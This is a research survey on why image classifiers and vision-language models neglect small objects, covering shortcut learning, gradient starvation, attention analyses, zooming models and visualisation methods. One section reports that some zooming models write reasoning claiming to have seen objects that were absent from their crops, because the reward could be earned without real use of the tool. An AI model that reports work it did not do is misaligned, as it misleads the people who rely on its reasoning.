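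Agarwal and colleagues extended the scene around an object so that the object filled less of the picture, then measured how much accuracy fell. This method avoids pasted squares, although software generated the new surroundings. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 32.6% for one CLIP model with a large vision transformer, and from 65.2% to 39.3% for the best of the 18 CLIP and SigLIP models. Higher resolution made little difference. A SigLIP 2 model scored 37.8% on the shrunken objects with 384-pixel images and 36.4% with 512-pixel images.

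For the model that fell to 32.6%, the share of errors attributed to the background rose from 15.7% to 30.2%. These errors rose from about 6% to 20% of all images, an increase that accounts for roughly half of the total drop. This may be an overestimate, because the attribution relies on heatmaps, and a coarse heatmap centred on a tiny object will extend into the background.

*DetailCLIP* (2022) also found that CLIP became steadily worse at finding images from text as the largest object in them took up less of the image. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows images dominated by a plane, motorcycle or bus in which CLIP barely finds the person. *ObjEmbed* (2026) gives three searches for small objects in which Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent model that summarises a whole image as one list of numbers, failed to return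 the right picture. The last two papers use selected examples, so they show that the problem persists but not how often it occurs.

Captions probably contribute to models' neglect of small objects. Abbasi and colleagues took 200,000 image-text pairs from LAION, used one model to list the objects in each caption and another to measure their areas in the image, and found that captions usually mention the largest object early. Caption writers seem to start with whatever takes up most of the picture, and they presumably leave out many small objects.

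Abbasi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why training might not correct such omissions. CLIP learns to pick the right text for an image from among b wrong ones. In a simplified model with very many independent details, a perfect representation has a similarity of 1 to the right text and about 0 to the others, so the right text gets a probability of

e / (e + b)

A representation that omits a fixed number of those details has the same similarities in the limit, and therefore the same loss. Real captions mention only a few details, and these are rarely independent, so the result is at most suggestive. It also doesn't predict which details the representation will omit.

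## Why training favours large and easily read cues

Averaging weakens the signal from a small object, and training often gives that signal too little weight, even when the object predicts the label better than anything else in the picture. Hermann and colleagues explain this with two properties of a cue. *Predictivity* is how often the cue alone gives the right label in the training images. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue, regardless of how well it predicts the label. The two are hard to separate in photographs, so the researchers began with artificial data in which they could set each one.

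### Two hidden features

Each artificial example has one of two labels and two hidden numbers, one for the core cue and one for the shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one label and on −μ for the other. As μ grows, the two curves overlap less, so the sign of the number matches the label more often. This rate, the cue's predictivity, is 90% when μ is about 1.28 and 85% when μ is about 1.04.

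The network doesn't receive the hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

x = (a₁ × z₁ × w₁) + (a₂ × z₂ × w₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the hidden numbers, w₁ and w₂ are random directions of length 1, and a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications. Multiplying a₁ by four makes the first cue's part of the input four times as large but leaves its predictivity unchanged. Amplification is the main measure of availability in these experiments. It represents both a stronger signal and one repeated in many places, such as a texture that covers many pixels.

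Some use of the shortcut is justified. Hermann and colleagues gave the two hidden numbers a correlation of 0.6 within each label. If the core cue is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the best possible classifier then weights the shortcut about 40% as heavily as the core cue. It is right 90.7% of the time, barely better than the core cue alone. The researchers therefore measured how far a network departs from this optimum:

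shortcut bias = (network's reliance on the shortcut) − (optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut)

They measured reliance by testing each classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of the hidden numbers. Reliance is 1 if the answers always follow the shortcut, −1 if they always follow the core cue, and 0 if they follow both equally.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the difference in amplification was large enough, they relied more on that cue even if it was less predictive. Adding layers increased the bias. Networks that only computed weighted sums had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear step, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also made some cues harder to extract by passing them through random network layers, and the networks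 relied more on cues that had passed through fewer of these layers.

A short calculation suggests why amplification matters. If a network's score is v × a × z, where z is a hidden number, a is its amplification and v is a weight that training adjusts, then the gradient for v is proportional to a. The resulting change in v is multiplied by a again in the score. The effect of one training step therefore grows with a², so a cue with four times the amplification starts with 16 times the effect. In a linear network trained with squared error, this advantage can disappear after long enough training, because the best-fitting weighted sum gives each hidden number the same influence whatever its amplification.

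### A circle and a square

Hermann and colleagues then turned the two hidden numbers into pictures. The core cue set the colour of a square, and the shortcut set the colour of a circle. Both shapes appeared at random, non-overlapping positions in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The square covered about 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the picture, and the circle covered one to five times as many.

They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from random weights. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

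A small square of one colour has no details to lose, unlike the shrunken objects from ImageNet photographs. The network could also get the same kind of information, colour, from either shape. But the pictures contained only two shapes, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly size matters in a cluttered photograph.

Hermann and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflict images fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier.

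They then made the background less available while controlling how well it predicted the label. They enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background, took away its colour, blurred it or added noise to it. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet when they trained only its last layer.

Removing the background is the clearest of these tests because it leaves the bird unchanged. Enlarging the bird also makes its details easier to see, so it changes the core cue as well as the shortcut. The researchers divided the picture into nine squares, put the bird in the middle one, and removed between one and eight of the others.

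A parallel test on CelebA is harder to interpret. The label was "attractive" and the supposed shortcut was smiling, but annotators may have called a face attractive partly because of its smile.

### How much availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They calculated how the network's predictions would change if the amplification of one cue changed slightly, and called the size of this effect the sensitivity to that cue. In a linear network, the sensitivity is the same for both cues. In a ReLU network, the first difference between them is

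sensitivity to cue 1 − sensitivity to cue 2 = 5670 × (m₁m₂)⁸ × (m₁² − m₂²) ÷ (m₁² + m₂²)⁹

where m₁ = a₁μ₁ and m₂ = a₂μ₂. Only the factor m₁² − m₂² can be negative, so the network leans towards whichever cue has the larger product of amplification and μ. If both cues are equally predictive, any advantage in availability decides the matter.

Take a core cue that is right 90% of the time and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time. The network leans towards the shortcut when

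1.04 × shortcut's amplification > 1.28 × core cue's amplification

which means that the shortcut has to be about 1.24 times as available. A shortcut that is right 75% of the time would have to be 1.9 times as available, and one that is right 60% of the time about 5.1 times.

Amplification probably grows more slowly than area. Repeating a value over k pixels gives a vector whose geometric length is √k times that of the single value. By this measure, an amplification ratio of 1.24 corresponds to an area about 1.5 times as large.

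These figures depend on several approximations. The proof treats the network as so wide that training hardly changes its internal features, and it replaces the exact formula for ReLU with a simpler one. It also assumes that examples with the same label lie very close together. The worked case does not meet this last condition, because the bell curves for predictivities of 90% and 85% overlap considerably.

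The formula also gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The sensitivities are equal for the first eight derivatives and differ only at the ninth, so the difference could be tiny in practice. If the formula did measure the size of the bias, the bias would peak when one product is about 1.4 times the other and then shrink towards zero. But in the experiment with the circle and square, the bias grew as the circle became larger.

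The theorem's result for linear networks is weak for another reason. Under these approximations, changing an amplification can only multiply all of a linear network's predictions by the same number, which the sensitivity measure ignores. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that linear networks have little shortcut bias.

### Gradient starvation

Another explanation is based on the loss function. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for networks trained with cross-entropy loss.

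Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score in favour of that label. The loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to s is −(1 − p). An image's influence on the weights is therefore proportional to 1 − p. At the start of training, p is about 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised p to 0.99, the image has one fiftieth of its original influence. A small cue in the same image then has little effect on the weights, however well it predicts the label.

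The invented collection of cows and camels shows how much this matters. The background matches the label in 950 of the 1,000 photographs. At the start, every photograph favours using the animal, with a total influence of 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. After the network has learned to give a probability of 0.95 to the label that matches the background, the total is

950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95

The animal's influence has fallen by 81%, and half of what remains comes from the 50 conflict images. If the network memorises those images, that half disappears. Without any conflict images, the network's predictions from the background can become ever more confident, and the animal's influence shrinks towards zero.

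Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two curved groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the groups slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and the boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting didn't change this.

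In their formal definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when there are two labels and two interacting features of unequal strength, in a network wide enough for a linear approximation. As Hermann and colleagues point out, this notion of strength combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem doesn't separate the effects of the two.

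Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the network's output score. The penalty discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, which helps it learn others. On the CelebA task of recognising blond hair, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. It doesn't need group labels for the training images, but the researchers tuned its settings separately for blond and dark hair, so part of the gain may come from changing the balance between the two hair-colour classes.

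They also tested it on coloured digits, with the link between colour and label reversed in the test images. It raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The low initial accuracy is weak evidence of starvation, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The digit therefore matched the label in only 75% of the training images, while the colour matched it in 80% to 90%, so even an ideal classifier would have relied more on colour.

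In a further test, on images with only the colour left, networks with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. The penalised network had also learned the digit's shape. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to learning chess from a book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm in itself, but it removes the incentive to learn chess.

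### Simplicity bias

Training can also favour a cue because the rule for using it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as well as possible using that cue alone. If negative numbers mean one label and positive numbers the other, the boundary needs only one piece, a cut at zero. If the labels alternate across five bands of numbers, it needs four.

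In a test with images, they placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and the vehicle both matched the label, and the two halves had the same area, so the digit had no advantage in size. They then shuffled one half at a time between pictures. Shuffling the vehicles did not change the predictions of four convolutional networks, while shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

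The preference can persist even when it lowers accuracy. In an artificial dataset, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and 49 complex cues were each right every time. Small networks classified about 95% of new examples correctly, but only 50% after Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple cue. The networks classified 98% to nearly 100% of their training examples correctly, so they had apparently memorised most of those where the simple cue was wrong. When trained without the simple cue, they learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

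These experiments measure only which cues affect a network's answer. The network may still represent some of the cues it ignores, as Kirichenko and colleagues' results with similar pictures suggest.

It is also unclear how well this measure of simplicity applies to photographs. For example, nobody knows how many straight pieces it takes to recognise a stethoscope. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier researchers used partly artificial datasets because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. They offer a rigorous definition of the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

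### When the shortcut becomes reliable

Engineers often train a network on one collection and then on another, and how well a shortcut predicts the label can change between the two. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether a network relies less on a shortcut later if the shortcut is unreliable early in training. They laid a faint texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. At a match rate of 10%, the texture is useless for predicting the label.

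The table shows accuracy on conflict images. The researchers trained only a new classifier on fixed image features for the second column, but trained whole convolutional networks for the last two.

| Texture matches object | Fixed features | Whole network | Whole network after one further pass with a highly predictive texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
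| 50% | 50.8% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With fixed features, accuracy fell mostly between 75% and 100%. This fits gradient starvation, because even a minority of conflict images keeps the object useful for lowering the loss. When the whole network was trained, accuracy fell much sooner, perhaps because training could also change the features to detect the texture better.

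One pass through images with a highly predictive texture removed most of the protection, and after 48 passes all the networks followed the texture on every conflict image. More of the protection survived in a similar experiment with digits. After one further pass, a small convolutional network scored 63.3% on conflict images if the early match rate had been 25%, and 12.5% if it had been 75%.

Making the images harder to see didn't help if the texture still predicted every label. With fixed features, accuracy on conflict images was 5.6% for degraded images and 11.4% for clear ones. Blur and noise did help on Waterbirds, where Hermann and colleagues applied them only to the background. Degrading the whole picture can hide the harder cue while leaving the easier one readable.

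### A game between training images

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) uses mathematics developed for competing strategies in a population. In the model, each training image is a player with two strategies. It can strengthen a part of the network that detects the core cue or a part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is how much the strategy reduces the loss on that image, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads to more images.

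Using the core cue can work better than using the shortcut, but only if enough other images strengthen the same part of the network. If every training step averages over all the images, the network eventually relies on the shortcut. If each step uses a small random batch, some batches happen to contain many images that strengthen the part of the network that uses the core cue, and under the theorem's conditions the network eventually relies on that cue.

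The model assumes that the two parts already exist and are largely separate. Li and colleagues found some support for this in a small network trained on coloured digits, where three of the 32 units in the last hidden layer tracked the digit and another tracked the colour. The two parts may be less separate in larger networks.

Their test of batch size also used coloured digits, with the colour matching the label 90% of the time. Held-out accuracy was 97.1% when each training step used all the images and 98.1% when each step used a batch of 128. Conflict images, in which the colour does not match the label, make up a tenth of such a test set, so the two networks got at most 29% and 19% of them wrong. Both networks therefore classified most conflict images by the digit rather than the colour, and the difference between the networks was small.

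Li and colleagues also report that networks learn first from whatever causes the most variation between images. They attribute 25.4% of the variation in their pictures to colour and 16.6% to the two groups of digits. The true gap between colour and shape is probably much wider. Since 90% of the digits in one group are red and 90% in the other are green, colour alone would make the digit groups account for about 16.3% of the variation (0.8² × 25.4%), which leaves only about 0.3% for the shapes of the digits.

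### Where the explanations disagree

Studies disagree most clearly about batch size. According to Li and colleagues, small batches should favour the core cue. Shah and colleagues searched over batch sizes, learning rates and other settings, but the best networks still relied on the simple cue alone. Hermann and colleagues also found shortcut bias with batches of 64. These results don't refute Li and colleagues' theorem, because the networks may not have met its conditions, but small batches are clearly not enough to prevent shortcut bias.

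The role of the loss function is less settled. Pezeshki and colleagues derived gradient starvation for cross-entropy, but Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error and still found a bias, so starvation in that form can't be the whole explanation. The equations for gradient starvation apply to a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights, while Hermann and colleagues' theorem predicts no bias in linear networks. Training linear classifiers on the same artificial data with each loss, with and without the penalty, would show whether the loss or the nonlinear step matters more.

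Simplicity, as Shah and colleagues define it, doesn't explain the effect of size, because enlarging a coloured circle doesn't change the number of cuts needed to separate its colours. Availability covers both size and ease of extraction, but explanations based on it can be circular. Hermann and colleagues inferred that the Waterbirds background was more available partly because the network used it more than its predictivity justified, so availability can't also explain that behaviour. Their changes to the background are stronger evidence because they chose the changes before measuring the response.

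The explanations also lead to different predictions about a classifier that tells doctors from nurses. Suppose someone crops every training photograph more closely around the chest, so that the stethoscope covers more of the picture but its predictivity stays the same. If availability depends on relative object size, the network should rely on the stethoscope more. If it depends on the number of straight pieces, cropping should make little difference as long as the face remains visible. On the gradient starvation account, cropping would increase reliance on the stethoscope only if the network could then learn it before becoming confident about most of the photographs from the face.

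## Small details in models that answer questions about images

The classifiers in these experiments answer one fixed question, so training can favour whichever cue makes it easiest to answer. People can ask a vision-language model about anything in a picture, including details that nobody considered when collecting the training images. These models still miss details, and one reason is that the component that generates the answer receives only a limited representation of the picture.

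### From picture to tokens

A common design has three parts. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns each N by N patch of the picture into a token. A connector converts these tokens into input that a language model can process. The language model then takes the image tokens, followed by the question, and generates the answer one token at a time. Some connectors pass on one token per patch, while others compress them into a smaller, fixed number of tokens.

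BLIP-2, a model from 2023, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Qwen-VL-Chat uses patches of the same width on pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024. Doubling the resolution therefore quadruples the number of patches. The computing cost can grow even faster, because a transformer compares every token with every other. With 256 tokens that makes about 65,000 comparisons, and with 1,024 it makes about a million. If the resolution grows by a factor α,

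number of patches: N² → α²N²

number of comparisons: N⁴ → α⁴N⁴

Higher resolution thus helps with small details, but tripling it already multiplies the comparisons by 81.

### Questions about small and large text

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, measured how much the size of a detail matters. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about words in photographs, because a model can rarely guess such words from the rest of the scene. They marked by hand the region that contains each answer, kept the 4,370 questions with only one such region, and grouped them by the region's relative size.

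The models answered each question twice, first with only the photograph and then with the photograph and a square crop around the answer that was enlarged to the model's full input size. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy without and with the crop.

| Model | Answer covers under 0.5% of the image | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% → 55.8% | 19.6% → 52.0% | 36.3% → 45.7% |
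| InstructBLIP | 21.8% → 69.6% | 30.6% → 61.6% | 45.3% → 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% → 70.0% | 47.7% → 65.4% | 50.7% → 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% → 70.4% | 65.1% → 75.5% | 68.6% → 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% → 75.6% | 72.8% → 81.3% | 69.2% → 71.7% |

Without the crop, the accuracy of the first four models falls steadily as the text gets smaller. Compared with its score on medium text, GPT-4o scores 7 points lower on small text and slightly lower on large text.

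These differences alone don't prove that size is the cause, since questions about small text might be harder for other reasons. The crop tests this because the question stays the same. Cropping helped all five models most with the smallest text, although GPT-4o gained only slightly more there (9.9 points) than on medium text (8.5). With the crop, four of the five models were more accurate on small text than on large text. So the questions about small text were not harder in themselves, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that size causes the failures.

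However, the crop enlarges the text, restores detail that shrinking the photograph had removed, shows the model where the answer is and leaves out other text, so the experiment measures the combined effect of these changes. Individual errors also differ in kind. BLIP-2 used the detail when it misread "moma" as "ama", but it failed to detect a small street sign until the researchers zoomed in.

### Attention in the right place

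Zhang and colleagues examined attention weights to find out whether the models failed to locate the text or failed to read it. When a transformer updates a token, it mixes in numbers from other tokens, and the attention weights set each token's share. The researchers calculated how much weight each patch received as the model began its answer.

Some patches receive high weights whatever the question is. To correct for this, the researchers divided each patch's weight by its weight when the model had to write a general description of the image. They called the result relative attention, and used it to define

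attention ratio = relative attention inside the answer's box ÷ average relative attention inside all boxes of that size

If the total attention is 6 inside the answer's box and 3 inside the average box, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the answer's region receives no more attention than a typical region.

In the four open models, the average ratio was above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models usually locate the text but can't make out its details.

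The ratio is limited evidence for this, because another region may receive even more attention than the right one. Attention weights also don't show whether the numbers computed from a patch encode the letters, or whether those numbers affect the answer.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the model's attention is connected with the answer's location. When the researchers used relative attention to choose the crop automatically, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 47.8% to 55.2%. On V\*, a test with much larger photographs, the same method raised accuracy only from 42.4% to 47.6%, but accuracy reached 62.3% when the researchers divided each photograph into blocks and calculated the attention for each block separately. Shrinking such a large photograph may remove the detail before the model can locate it.

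### Size, sharpness, clutter and position

Small text in photographs is often harder for models to read because it contains few pixels and usually has more text around it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) separated these factors in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* by asking five open models to read random numbers on a white background.

They first varied sharpness while keeping the size constant, by shrinking each number and enlarging it again. Accuracy rose steeply with the font size of the shrunken digits up to about 8 pixels, then levelled off. This threshold was the same for all five models and roughly matched the point at which people can read the digits.

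This helps explain the TextVQA results. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, 0.5% of the area is about 250 pixels, so a line of text four times as wide as it is high would be about 8 pixels high. For BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, much of the text in the smallest group was probably near or below the threshold. This supports the first meaning of "ignore", in which the detail is lost before it reaches the network.

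The researchers then kept the sharpness at the threshold and enlarged the numbers up to 5.5 times. This added no detail, yet most of the models read the larger numbers better, so lost detail can't be the whole explanation. Larger numbers cover more patches, so the model has more tokens for them. Training may also matter, because captions mostly describe large objects. Qwen-VL-Chat, whose developers trained it on a large collection of artificial images of text, read small numbers about as well as large ones. This suggests the other models had never learned to read small text well, although Qwen-VL-Chat also divides its pictures into more patches than they do.

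To test the effect of clutter, the researchers added up to nine other numbers and labelled each with a letter. Accuracy fell as they added more. Qwen-VL-Chat made no errors at a font size of 12, but lost 10 points at a font size of 8.

Accuracy also depended on where the number was in the picture. With nine other numbers present, Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy differed by 58 points between its best and worst positions. Four of the five models also read a number more accurately when a vertical boundary between patches cut through it than when it lay inside one patch. A number that crosses a boundary contributes to two tokens, which may make it easier to read.

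### Models that zoom in

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Some newer models can crop and enlarge part of a picture, then process the result before they answer. Researchers test them on collections of high-resolution photographs. V\* has 191 images averaging 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, according to *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026). HR-Bench 8K has 200 larger images, and each question appears four times with the answer options in a different order, according to *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026). *MuSEAgent* (2026) reports that ZoomBench has 845 questions about fine details.

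*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithTWI, a zooming model made by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FaithTWI |
|---|---|---|
| V\* | 78.5% | 90.1% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 67.9% | 77.3% |
| ZoomBench | 42.6% | 56.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 scored 42.4% on V\* without cropping, so models have improved a great deal on this test. V\* has only 191 questions, so the 90.1% score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The ZoomBench score shows that fine details remain difficult for a model of this size.

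Zooming itself may account for little of the improvement in some cases. Zhao and colleagues tested three earlier models, DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, with and without the zoom tool. The models used the tool on more than 94% of questions, but it raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. When the researchers repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%.

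They also tested whether the models' written reasoning matched the crops. They replaced each model's first crop with one that contained the object in question or with a random one that didn't, then checked what the model wrote next.

| Model | Denied an object that was in the crop | Reported an object that was not in the crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
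| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTWI | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes reported the object almost every time, whatever the crop contained, so a zoom step in the written reasoning is poor evidence that it used the crop. The model still had the whole photograph and might have recognised the object there.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are responsible. If a model can answer a question from the whole photograph, it earns the reward for a correct answer whether or not it uses the crop. Much as in gradient starvation, an easier route removes the incentive to learn the harder one. They therefore trained FaithTWI on questions that met the condition

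accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole image alone ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement. They measured both accuracies with the current version of the model, because a question that requires zooming early in training may not require it later. FaithTWI's low error rates fit their explanation, though they also changed the reward to favour correct answers without zooming when the model didn't need the tool.

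### When prior knowledge overrides the picture

A detail can be large and sharp and still have no effect on the answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. They then asked five commercial models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

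The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of picture, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.1%.

Small size may add to the problem. The models scored 17.6% on altered shoe logos but 0.4% on altered car logos, which usually cover less of the picture. The logos also differ in design, so this comparison is only suggestive. Removing or changing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.1%. The background helps a model recognise the subject, and prior knowledge of the subject then works like a shortcut to the usual number, since nearly every puma in the training data has four legs.

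Vo and colleagues also tested whether a model represents the extra leg. They trained a linear classifier on the output of the image encoder from LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The encoder therefore seems to represent the extra leg, but the rest of the model seems not to use that information.

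The researchers made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing. They also ran the test on plain rectangles, which don't come in a familiar number. The classifier scored 99.4% on these and the complete model only 65.5%, so poor counting may explain part of the complete model's failure.

The problem persists in newer models. GPT-5 scored 30.7% on Vo and colleagues' test. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that GPT-5's accuracy on counting questions fell from 93.2% for original pictures to 15.1% for altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 84.1% to 19.5%.

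*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, counted parts in 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had an ordinary picture and an altered one with parts added or removed. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so general difficulty with counting explains only a minority of the errors. They gave the usual number more often when parts were missing (64% to 67% of cases) than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%).

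Simple remedies helped only a little. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. The researchers ran the main test with reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four of the models added only 3.8 points.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave less attention to the counted parts when they answered with the usual number. In the TextVQA result, by contrast, attention to the relevant region was about equally strong for correct and incorrect answers. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model has to read a sign to report its text but can answer a question about a puma's legs once it has recognised the puma. Increasing the attention to the counted parts reduced the bias, which is better evidence than the attention weights alone that the models had useful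 information and underused it.

### When the instruction narrows the answer

A model may also leave out a detail because the question is about something else. Psychologists call a similar effect in people inattentional blindness. In a well-known experiment, many people who were counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for an equivalent in AI models by comparing their answers to open and narrow instructions:

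inattentional gap = report rate with the open instruction − report rate with the narrow instruction

The calculation includes only items where the model reports the detail when given an open instruction. This excludes details that the model can't report at all.

For the test with images, Shin placed a translucent disc or a yellow star on 12 chest images, in different positions, to make 48 images. Each object was 4% as wide as the image, so it covered less than 0.2% of a square image. Shin asked four models to count pairs of ribs and, separately, to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial.

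The models reported the star in 79% to 96% of the pictures with the open instruction. When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never reported it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reported it in 50% of the pictures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. The results for the disc were similar, although Sonnet reported it in 70% of the pictures while counting.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the narrow task, because the open instruction also hinted at an artificial object. With that instruction, GPT-4o reported such an object in 36% of the pictures that had none, though none of the models did so while counting ribs. Two of the 12 images were not X-rays and two others were duplicates, but excluding them didn't change the direction of the results.

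These results best fit the one of the four meanings of "ignore" in which the model represents a detail but doesn't use it. If the image encoder runs without the question, it produces the same image tokens for both instructions, so any detail the model can include in its answer to one is also available for the other. Commercial developers don't always publish their designs, so this may not apply to all four models. Leaving out the star is also reasonable when the instruction is to count ribs, but an omission becomes a fault when the person asking would want to know about the omitted detail.

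Shin also used written radiology scenarios without images, which test reporting rather than vision. When asked for a detailed assessment of a lung nodule, GPT-4o mentioned a second, life-threatening finding only 8% of the time, compared with about 100% with the open instruction. Among newer models, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding in its valid answers to narrow instructions, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 83% to 96% of cases.

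Shin asked a second model to look for omissions in 24 written scenarios, and it identified the missing finding in all of them. It also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 scenarios that had no second finding. With images, the second model could recover only details that survive resizing and that it can recognise.

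## How visualisation methods show what a model relied on

Researchers who swap a background or add a fifth leg first have to decide which cue to test. Visualisation methods can also point to a cue that nobody suspected. Most produce a heatmap of each region's estimated influence on the model's answer. Others produce a new image that shows what raises a label's score. Each method measures something slightly different, so the meaning of a hot or cold region depends on the method used.

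### Covering part of the image

Occlusion is the most direct method. Someone covers a square of the image, runs the model again and records the change:

effect of a region = score on the original image − score with the region covered

Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 6.0 for "doctor". If the score falls to 2.5 when a grey square covers the face and to 5.9 when it covers the stethoscope, the effects of the two regions, measured as the drop in score, are 3.5 and 0.1. A negative effect means that the region lowered the score for the label. Moving the square across the whole image produces a heatmap of these effects.

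Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried occluding squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. A square that size covers about 2.4% of a 224 by 224 image, so over a stethoscope it would also hide some of the coat, and the measured effect would come from hiding both. Occlusion is also slow, because moving the square eight pixels at a time requires running the model 576 times for one photograph.

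### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change a label's score, and it is brightest where the effect is largest. Computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same kind of backward pass to find how each weight affects the loss.

The gradient for a pixel measures how sensitive the model's score is to that pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributed to the score. If the score is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixel values, the gradient for x₁ is 2 in every image, including images where x₁ is zero and contributes nothing. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, but it still doesn't measure contribution.

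Gradient maps show fine detail but often fail to distinguish between labels. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for the two animals were nearly identical. They also asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers which of the two kinds of object in an image each map was for. With guided backpropagation, a gradient map that keeps only positive signals, the workers were right 44% of the time, no better than guessing. Combining this method with Grad-CAM raised the figure to 61%.

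### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, which still record where things are in the image. For a chosen label with score y, it first gives each feature map k a weight:

αₖ = average over all cells of (∂y / ∂Aₖ)

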